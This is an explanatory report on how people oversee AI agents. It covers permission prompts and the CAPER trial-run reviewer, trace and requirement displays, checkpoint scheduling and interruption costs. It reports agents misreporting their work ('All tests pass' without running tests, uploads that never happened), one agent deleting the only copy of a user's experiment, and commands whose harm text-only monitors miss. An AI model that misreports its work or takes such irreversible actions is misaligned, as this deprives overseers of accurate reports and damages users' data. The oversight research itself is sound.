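People and most automated reviewers judge a command by its text, which may not reveal what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that asks to run "make clean && make", a standard way to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, and the permission prompt would look the same whether those instructions delete only the old build files or delete the source code and its history.

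The user could catch this error only by opening the instruction file, because the prompt doesn't show it. Anthropic's testers had an easier task because their command was clearly dangerous as written. People would probably catch even fewer errors of this kind.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called CAPER that runs an agent's command before anyone approves it. CAPER saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and whether it tried to use the network. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

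One evaluation compared CAPER with five reviewers that judge only text. One set of 682 tasks contained a range of possible harms. Another set of 102 tasks hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, and each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Reviewer | Harmful outcomes, varied tasks | Harmful outcomes, hidden harm | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
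| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Five text-only reviewers | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Claude Code's auto mode, one of the five, had harmful outcome rates of 14.8% and 62.7%. The researchers ran its reviewer on an OpenAI model, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. Replacing its text-only review with CAPER's cut harm on the hidden tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. The agent and reviewing model stayed the same, so the improvement came from changing how the review worked.

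A simpler system might predict a command's effects without running it. When a model predicted them from the command and the files it used, harm on the hidden tasks fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER. But the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, the same share as when it had no information about effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues think the reviewer was too uncertain to approve these versions when it had only predictions. Users would probably switch off a reviewer that raised so many false alarms.

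Whether harm is caught also depends on who sees a command's effects and when. Another system in the comparison showed the agent itself the changes after each command and let it undo them. Harm still occurred in 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Nobody has tested CAPER's reports on people. The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that users would also judge effects better than commands, although they would still have to read each report. Trial runs are limited to effects that software can reverse. CAPER blocks network access during the trial because it can't take back a sent message or payment, so it couldn't do a trial run of the Lisbon hotel booking. The closest equivalent would be an approval prompt that showed the total price and cancellation terms from the booking page next to the user's original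 request for a refundable room.

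## How much of the agent's work should the user see?

When an agent works without asking for approval, the user has to find its mistakes in whatever record the interface provides. A full record may contain dozens of screenshots and paragraphs, but a short one may leave out the step that went wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, includes a task that shows the difficulty. A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent must work out how much they would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In half the attempts, it couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it guessed one and carried on. With four visits, each dollar of error in the five-year-old's ticket price changes the answer by four dollars.

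Whether the user could discover the guess depends partly on what the interface shows.

| Display | How it could reveal the guess | How the user could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Includes the step where the agent failed to find the price and estimated it | The step is one of many |
| Summary | Mentions the estimate, if the agent includes it | The agent may give only the final saving |
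| Live screen | Shows the agent leaving the ticket page without a youth price | The user has to be watching at that moment |
| Cited evidence | Links each price to a page, so the youth price has no link | A missing link is easy to overlook |
| Requirements and assumptions | Lists the guessed price as an assumption | The list may be incomplete |

### Checking a full trace

In the first of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, the agent whose plans users can edit. Its interface showed the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, a live browser and screenshots. The researchers wanted to see how people check an agent while multitasking, so participants ran the aquarium task alongside two others, ordering a pizza and listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe site.

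Ten of the 12 aquarium attempts ended with a wrong answer. Three of the six people whose agent had guessed the youth price noticed the guess, but none of the three found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching the live screen at the right time.

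Errors were less common in the other tasks, but the trace didn't always help people find them. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two. Five of the ten completed recipe lists were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to a section of appetisers whose heading was already visible. The trace listed the agent's actions, so it had no entry for the section the agent missed.

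Participants found the text and screenshots repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong, so a plausible guess at a ticket price would not prompt them to check. One person noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

This study had no second interface for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors with a shorter record.

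### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

The second study compared three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to annotated screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available as well.

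Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers to questions such as which gyms near a New York park offered classes before 7 a.m. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
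| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

People who saw the requirements caught the most errors and rejected no right answers, so they weren't simply more suspicious. But each display had its own set of questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The scoring also differed between displays. Participants could answer that they had too little information to decide. The researchers counted this as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

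The requirements may also have helped indirectly, by prompting people to go back to the full trace. Participants consulted it eight times with the requirements, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some did so because they couldn't tell how the separate requirements fitted into the agent's work, and one called the context "very torn apart". The inconvenience may have made them check more carefully, but they also spent almost two minutes more per wrong answer than with the flowchart.

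On average, the 12 participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference. But the eight whom the researchers also asked about checking the agent's work ranked it first for that purpose, because it had the most detail.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another accepted an answer because it seemed logical that the agent had visited the right website and opened its staff directory.

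A wrong answer can come from the same outline as a right one. "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four, subtract the cost of the passes" describes the aquarium task correctly whether the agent read the youth price or made it up. Suppose 90% of correct runs and 85% of wrong runs look reasonable in outline. A user who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only about 51% after seeing a reasonable outline. People seem to treat the outline as much stronger evidence, perhaps because they are judging whether they would have approached the task the same way. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake when they trusted the tidy but faulty currency plan.

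An outline is more useful when the error is in the approach, because it can show that a step is missing but usually not that a step was done badly. One participant caught a wrong list of family hikes by noticing that the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children.

Evidence can also give false reassurance. Some people accepted a wrong answer because they saw a screenshot for each criterion, without opening all the screenshots or checking whether they supported the answer. Citations can be awkward to check. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a tool for verifying web agents' work, points out that a link may open a page without the filters and sorting the agent used. If the hotel agent cited its search results with such a link, the user might see a different list of hotels and have to rebuild the search to check the choice.

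### Faster checking, but no clear gain in accuracy

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants checked four answers with this interface and another four with an ordinary trace. Two answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves.

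The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = correction for small samples × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation.

For example, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 seconds with the new interface. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives an effect size of −0.67. Multiplying this by the small-sample correction, about 0.97 here, gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

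| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

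The confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could be quite different from the estimates. The interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline, so the researchers found no meaningful gain but couldn't rule one out. The interval for speed includes a slight slowdown, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 independent judgements of wrong answers with each interface instead of 24. Small studies like these are better at uncovering problems, such as the guessed youth price, than at showing which design helps users catch more errors.

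The increase in confidence is still a concern, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer are less likely to recheck it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the user saw a tick. In a working product, a model would have to write the list, and it could add its own mistakes.

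The set-up may also have hidden a benefit of listing the requirements, because many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The list might help more when people check only what the interface shows, but misleading ticks would then also do more harm.

### What assumptions reveal

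Participants particularly liked the lists of assumptions, because they showed choices the agent had made without asking. Some of these choices seemed to depend on a website's layout. When the agent priced tickets for the Seattle Children's Museum, which displayed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed the family lived in Washington State. For the Seattle Aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently assumed the family lived outside the state. A user who saw only the two final answers would have no reason to suspect that the agent had made opposite assumptions about the same family.

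A list of assumptions also helps when more than one answer is reasonable. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three people who noticed this differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The agent couldn't have known which they wanted. Asking about every such choice would be tiring, but a short list would let the user correct the few that matter.

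These lists are less useful for errors the agent doesn't recognise as choices. If it misreads a price, it won't list that as an assumption. Two participants worried that a very short list meant something was missing. Every participant said the agent had not searched thoroughly enough on at least one task, and one explained, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." To address this, an interface could list the information the agent failed to find and the sources it did not open.

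### Watching a live screen

A live screen lets the user stop a mistake before it takes effect. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of supervision on 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or a shop that adds an extra item to the basket. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. To keep the agent's behaviour the same for everyone, supervisors watched recordings, which they could pause, allow to continue or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

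Tang and colleagues' detailed figures show that supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, not the 14 they report. In four others, everyone avoided it in both conditions, and in the remaining two, supervisors avoided it less often. The largest increase was for the ticked box, where 80% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone.

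The agent's own behaviour probably explains much of the improvement. When Operator worked without supervision in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 at least 90% of the time, but avoided the other five between 25% and 82% of the time. On four of those five designs, they did better than people working alone. The exception was a website that misled people into thinking they had to register. People working alone avoided this 40% of the time, and supervisors 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so two or three people could account for that difference.

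Supervisors also tended to end a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't identified, but the study had no harmless websites on which to measure false alarms.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Similarly, the hotel agent's user might check the chosen room carefully but miss a better one just below it.

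The interface showed Operator's text plan beside its browser, a layout that several commercial agents use. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, for example that it had picked a product because it was the cheapest, and this guessing left them less attention for the page itself. Tang and colleagues recommend putting brief explanations and warnings on the webpage, but they didn't test this. They also compared the split screen only with participants working alone, so some of the narrowing of attention may come from following someone else's choices rather than from the layout.

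More explanation could also make people less critical. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for checking AI answers and found that people trusted the answers more, and were more likely to accept them, when they had explanations written by a language model than when they had only the PDF. An explanation of why Operator chose a product would save the user from guessing, but it might also persuade them to accept a poor choice.

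### Steps that a user can audit

Showing less detail can help if the interface groups the details sensibly. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. An early version highlighted every cell the agent had changed, which people found overwhelming. The later version shows the formula behind the changes, the cells it reads from and a short explanation. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user has one formula to check. The agent pauses after each step that changes the data or affects later steps, and the user can question or edit that step before the agent continues.

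Sixteen people used Pista for one financial task and an ordinary version of the same agent for another. The ordinary version changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised its work.

| Average per session | Ordinary agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subtasks completed correctly | 50% | 53% |
| Issues detected | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

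Pista most clearly improved participants' understanding. After using it, they said significantly more, in the statistical sense, about what the agent had done and how its formulas worked. The evidence on errors is weaker. The averages amount to 34 issues with Pista and 28 with the ordinary agent, and Sabouri and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. The counts include issues that the software pointed out, and the researchers don't report the total number of errors, so detection rates can't be compared.

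Better understanding also did little to improve the finished spreadsheets, which met only about half of the requirements either way. People may have understood a faulty formula without realising it was faulty, or recognised the fault without managing to fix it. The formula display's contribution is also unclear, since only 6 of the 16 participants used it, while 15 used the feature for trying out alternative versions.

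Sabouri and colleagues argue that users should take part in the work as it happens instead of reviewing it afterwards. Participants said Pista helped them catch problems they would otherwise have missed. But one said that because they trusted it more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", and called this a big deal for real use. Like the green ticks, visible steps can reassure people even if they don't examine them.

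### Does the record match what happened?

All of these displays depend on an accurate record. The software around an agent usually logs its actions automatically, but the agent writes the summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares logs with summaries in 5,851 coding sessions from real developers.

On average, an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made only four claims, so a report had to leave most actions out. Many actions, such as opening a file, aren't worth mentioning. This measure counts opening a file and deleting one equally, so it can't show how often reports left out something the user needed to know.

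The reports were also less reliable when agents departed from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the actions in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, editing and running commands, and compared their order. When agents followed their plans, the reports tended to match the log. The further agents departed, the more the reports resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). An agent that planned to test its code but never did might still report the planned sequence. Some of this pattern may come from the method, since a log with few types of action would match both the plan and the report poorly. Controlling for the length of all three records barely changed the result, but a long record can still contain few types of action.

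Agents sometimes confidently reported work they had never done. One reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another reported uploading its changes when the log contained no upload. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found no supporting action for 63. They drew this sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so it doesn't give an overall error rate.

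An agent's stated reasoning is an even less complete record of its work than its actions are. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained any of the agent's thinking, and the typical entry was 40 characters long. Reasons that an agent gives afterwards may be rationalisations, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge about their data. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so even a full trace may not show why an agent acted as it did.

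Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces flag claims about results, such as "All tests pass", if the log contains no action that verified them. Having a model do this automatically would be risky, because the model in their study accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers had judged unsupported. An interface that relied on it might have put a tick beside those claims. A safer design might show the test command and its output next to the claim, and show a clear notice when the log contains no test.

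## How often should an agent pause for a check?

Someone has to decide when the user should check an agent's work, however clear the record of it is. An agent that pauses after every step may take up more attention than the job is worth. If it pauses only at the end, it may have based 40 steps on a wrong date, and the user then has to find the mistake and wait while the agent repeats the work. Horvitz's threshold doesn't settle how often to pause, because it treats each action separately.

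In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the question as a scheduling problem. They calculate where to put checkpoints (scheduled pauses for the user to check the work so far) to minimize the time it takes to finish the task correctly.

### How people deal with an agent's error

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. After a practice task, participants checked only the finished result. They usually went through four stages:

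- Confirmation: the user compares the result with the request.
- Diagnosis: if something is wrong, the user goes through the steps in order to find the first error.
- Correction: the user tells the agent what to change.
- Redo: the agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

Participants corrected the agent in 33 of the 40 trials. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed checking.

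An extra checkpoint always adds a confirmation. In return, it shortens diagnosis and redo if the agent has made an error by then.

### The cost equation

Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time still needed to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T(m − 1)].

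The sum (Σ) covers every step m from i + 1 to j, since any of them could contain the first error. The terms are:

- confirm: the time the user needs for the check after step j, whether or not there is an error.
- P(no error) × T(j): the chance that all the steps since i are right, multiplied by the shortest expected time for the rest of the task.
- P(first error at m): the chance that step m is wrong and the steps between i and m are right. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that the first error is at the second step is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.
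- diagnose: the time needed to inspect each step from i + 1 to m.
- correct: the time needed to explain the fix.
- redo: the time the agent needs to repeat steps m to j.
- T(m − 1): the shortest expected time from the last step known to be right. The agent can fail at the corrected step again.

The equation leaves out the time the agent takes to do each step the first time, which is the same for every schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction term when they place checkpoints, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the check happens.

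The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. With one step left, the end check is the only option. With two steps left, the next check can come after either step, so the program evaluates both options and keeps the better one. It then uses that result to compare the options one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the start.

### A two-step example

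An example task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of success. Every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time, and the calculation leaves out the correction term.

Once the user has confirmed the first step, only the second step and the end check remain. The check takes 1 unit. One time in five the step is wrong, so the user spends 1 unit inspecting it, the agent spends 1 unit repeating it, and the user has to check again:

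T₁ = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + T₁) = 1.75.

From the start of the task, with a single check at the end, the expected time is

T₀ = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + T₀) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75) = 2.95.

The first bracket is for an error at step 1, where the user inspects one step and the agent repeats two. The second is for an error at step 2, where the user inspects two steps and the agent repeats one. With an extra check after the first step, the expected time is

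T₀ = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + T₀) = 3.5.

The extra check therefore wastes time on average. A less reliable agent changes the answer:

| Chance that each step succeeds | One check at the end | Extra check after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 3.50 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |

The two schedules take equally long when each step succeeds about 62% of the time. In a longer task, an early error can spoil many more steps, so checkpoints save time at higher success rates too.

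### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university community. Each simulated agent worked at a fixed speed and made its errors at chosen points. Participants supervised a shopping task of 8 steps, an image-editing task of 12 and a cooking game of 16. They did each task once with the calculated checkpoints and once with end review (checking only the finished result). All six trials contained an error, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. A seventh trial contained none, so that participants wouldn't expect an error every time.

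Tasks took 13.54% less time with checkpoints than with end review, averaging 229 seconds instead of 265. Participants spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because there was less to review. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the pauses disrupted their task.

The saving depended on where the agent went wrong:

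| Position of the error | Effect of checkpoints on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

When the error came late, the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little work to repeat.

Real errors often start early. In the 95 failed runs by teams of agents that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. A language model labelled where each fault entered, and no person has yet checked a sample of its labels. But some runs already had a human label, and in 59% of those the model placed the fault within one step of it. When the two labels differed, the model's was usually earlier.

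The 13.54% saving is probably higher than users would get across all their tasks, because the comparison covers only runs with an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have none. If checkpoints slowed these error-free runs by 4.5%, as they did when the error came late, the average saving would be roughly 8%.

The measured times may also include waiting that participants didn't experience. Seven trials of about four minutes add up to nearly half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The agent's work made up 78% of the measured time, and the researchers set its speed in advance.

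The experiment compared the calculated schedule only with end review, so it also doesn't show that people need this particular equation to place checkpoints. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues tried schedules that placed checkpoints at random, and the best of these took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule. Choosing a sensible number of checks seems to matter more than finding the exact best positions.

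### When the user misses the error

The equation assumes that a user who checks always notices any error. The check at the end would then catch anything the earlier checks had not covered, so every schedule would produce a correct result, and the schedule would affect only how long the task takes. Zhou and colleagues therefore report times and opinions, not the share of errors that participants caught.

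Real users miss errors. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' first study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those five, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step where the problem began.

An extra check can increase the expected time if the user misses errors there. In the two-step example with 50% success, the extra check reduces the expected time from 8.5 to 8 when the user catches every error. If the user catches only half the errors at that check but always notices them at the end, the agent sometimes does the second step for nothing, and the expected time rises to 9. The early check saves time only if the user catches more than 75% of the errors there.

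Missing an error at a checkpoint can also lead the user to look for it in the wrong place later. The equation treats everything before a passed checkpoint as correct. If the hotel agent enters the wrong dates at step 3 and the user approves the work at step 10, then notices a problem at the end, they would start looking at step 11.

The latest screen may not show the error either. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs whose first mistakes people had marked. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged on its own. About 43% of failed runs had no single mistake that decided the outcome, so the diagnosis stage has no clear first error to find in them.

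Even a user who finds the error may not fix its cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to correct it in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. If a user tells the hotel agent to click the right date but doesn't notice that its plan contains the wrong one, the agent may make the same error on the next website.

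### Checks for more reliable agents

The simulated agents failed at 7% to 12.5% of their steps. Agents that fail less often need fewer checks. In a simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the success rate per step was 70% or lower. At 99%, the best schedule had only one check, at the end. About 15% of runs at that rate would still contain an error, but finding it at the end would take less time on average than checking along the way.

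Longer tasks make intermediate checks worthwhile again. When errors are rare, the equation gives approximately

best gap between checks ≈ √(2 × check time ÷ (error rate × time to inspect and redo one step)).

In the simulation, a check took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 and redoing one took 10. With those times, the best gap between checks is about 4 steps when 9% of steps go wrong and about 12 when 1% do. Even at the 1% error rate, a 200-step task would need about 16 checks. The best gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the error rate has to fall to a quarter for the gap to double.

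Evenly spaced checks are not always best, because some steps are riskier than others. When Zhou and colleagues set the success rate at 75% for four steps in the middle of the task and at 90% or more for the rest, the calculation put more checks around those four.

The equation also assumes that an agent never recovers from an error without help. Rahman and colleagues found that errors do tend to spread. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these rates rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Even so, agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained an error.

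Agents recovered much more often in software tasks (72%) than in computer use (19%). Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can help a coding agent find its mistake. A checkpoint is probably more useful on a task like the hotel booking, where a website will accept the wrong dates without showing an error.

### Actions that can't be undone

The equation includes only time. It would leave out a check before the agent confirms a non-refundable room, because redoing that step takes ten seconds, even though the user might lose 300 euros if the room is wrong. If the agent gets this step wrong 1% of the time, the expected loss is 3 euros per booking, and most people would spend ten seconds on a check to avoid that.

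Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that future systems have mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Such a check has to come before the action, unlike the checks in the equation, which come after a step, and the agent has to wait for the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a request is pending, the user's rejection may arrive after the damage is done.

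A mandatory check is easiest to design when the risky step is predictable, like the button that confirms a reservation. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run that still counted as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large folder that held the only copy of a long experiment. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a list of forbidden commands would probably miss many too. A reviewer that looks at an action's effects, as CAPER does, has a better chance of catching a deletion nobody expected.

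### The cost of calling the user back

The equation includes the time a user spends on a check, but not the effort of leaving other work and returning to it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded what 16 people did while an agent built a web tool or generated a video for them. With an ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. Six described a second interruption when they had to stop their other activity to check on the agent.

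Psychologists measure part of this disruption as resumption lag, the time a person needs to restart a task after an interruption. *Task Interruption*, by Altmann and Trafton, reports an experiment in which people took 3.8 seconds to resume, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

How long people take to resume a task depends on when they are interrupted. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, interrupted 12 people who were planning routes, editing documents and sorting email. They chose the moments from earlier measurements of pupil size, which indicates mental effort. A good moment was just after the last edit to a document, and a bad one was between placing the cursor and typing. People took 2.06 seconds to resume after interruptions at the best moments, 6.69 seconds at the worst and 5.66 seconds at random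 ones. The best moment was usually only a few seconds away, so an interface could reasonably wait for it.

Adding a few seconds to each check hardly changes how often an agent should pause. If a 10-second check takes 2 seconds longer, the best gap between checks grows from about 4.1 steps to 4.5, and if it takes 7 seconds longer, the gap grows to about 5.4. Any mistakes the pauses cause in the user's other work could matter more. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks such as adding numbers and answering questions about a text. Half were interrupted partway through some tasks, and the other half received the same extra work between tasks.

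The people interrupted partway through a task made about twice as many errors, roughly two in every ten tasks instead of one. They also found the interruptions more annoying and became more anxious. They took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Extra work between tasks caused no significant slowdown.

The people who were sometimes interrupted made about as many additional errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones, perhaps because they were keeping some attention free for the next interruption. If so, users who know that an agent may interrupt them at any moment could do worse at their other work even when it doesn't. A predictable schedule might reduce this effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

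Results are less consistent in research closer to office work. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster and with no difference in quality, but felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* reports that office workers took longer to resume when interrupted while switching between applications, although laboratory studies had found the opposite. Time to resume may therefore be a poor guide to how welcome an interruption is.

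Developers seem more willing to look at suggestions when they have just finished something. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professionals for five working days while an assistant offered to improve their code. They opened 52% of the offers that appeared after they committed (saved) a set of changes. Of the offers that appeared just after they rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. Users can't catch errors at a checkpoint they dismiss, though opening one doesn't mean they review it well.

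A natural break in the agent's task may still come at a bad moment for the user. If the next step can wait, the interface could let the user choose when to respond, as in the negotiated method that McFarlane tested.

An agent could also make it easier for users to resume their work after a check by giving them a short warning beforehand and leaving their windows where they were. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) found that people resumed a puzzle faster if they had a moment to prepare before the break, and more slowly if visual cues had changed when they came back.

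Frequent checkpoints would also compete with other alerts. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 employees for two weeks and counted an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour. An agent that asked for a check every four minutes would add 15 more an hour.

Another approach is to give users a reason to stay focused on the task while the agent works. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that lists decisions the user never specified and lets the user work on related ideas during the wait. Participants spent 13% of the waiting time in other tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it, and felt their attention was less fragmented. Some noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. But participants also rated the work as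 more mentally demanding (a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5), partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

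## How does the length of a turn change what a user can correct or stop?

Many agents have no scheduled checkpoints and hand back control only when they finish or have a question. Until then, a user who spots a mistake has to interrupt. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%. Most corrections therefore seem to come after a turn has ended, and a longer turn gives the agent more time to build on a mistake before then.

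Most turns are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in usage data Anthropic published in February 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes by January 2026. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed usually gave agents only small jobs when working on production software, and one said such a job took a "few dozen seconds to a minute".

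### Step by step or all at once

For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers worked on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in projects they already knew. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others divided it into subtasks and moved to the next only when they were satisfied with the previous one. Developers resolved 83% of the issues they took step by step and 38% of those they handed over whole.

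The gap is large, but the success rates cover only 29 issues, and the developers chose their own approach. One of them handed over self-contained issues whole and gave more guidance on issues that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the step-by-step issues were harder and the comparison understates the benefit of working step by step. But the developers who worked step by step also read the existing code more often (in 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15) and told the agent more about the project. Their knowledge may explain both why they chose that approach and why they succeeded.

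A fix counted as a success if the developer was satisfied enough to submit it, possibly after further tests. Nobody independently checked whether the code was correct, and a developer who has already accepted each piece may be more likely to accept the whole fix. Working step by step also took more effort, averaging 11 prompts per issue instead of 7.

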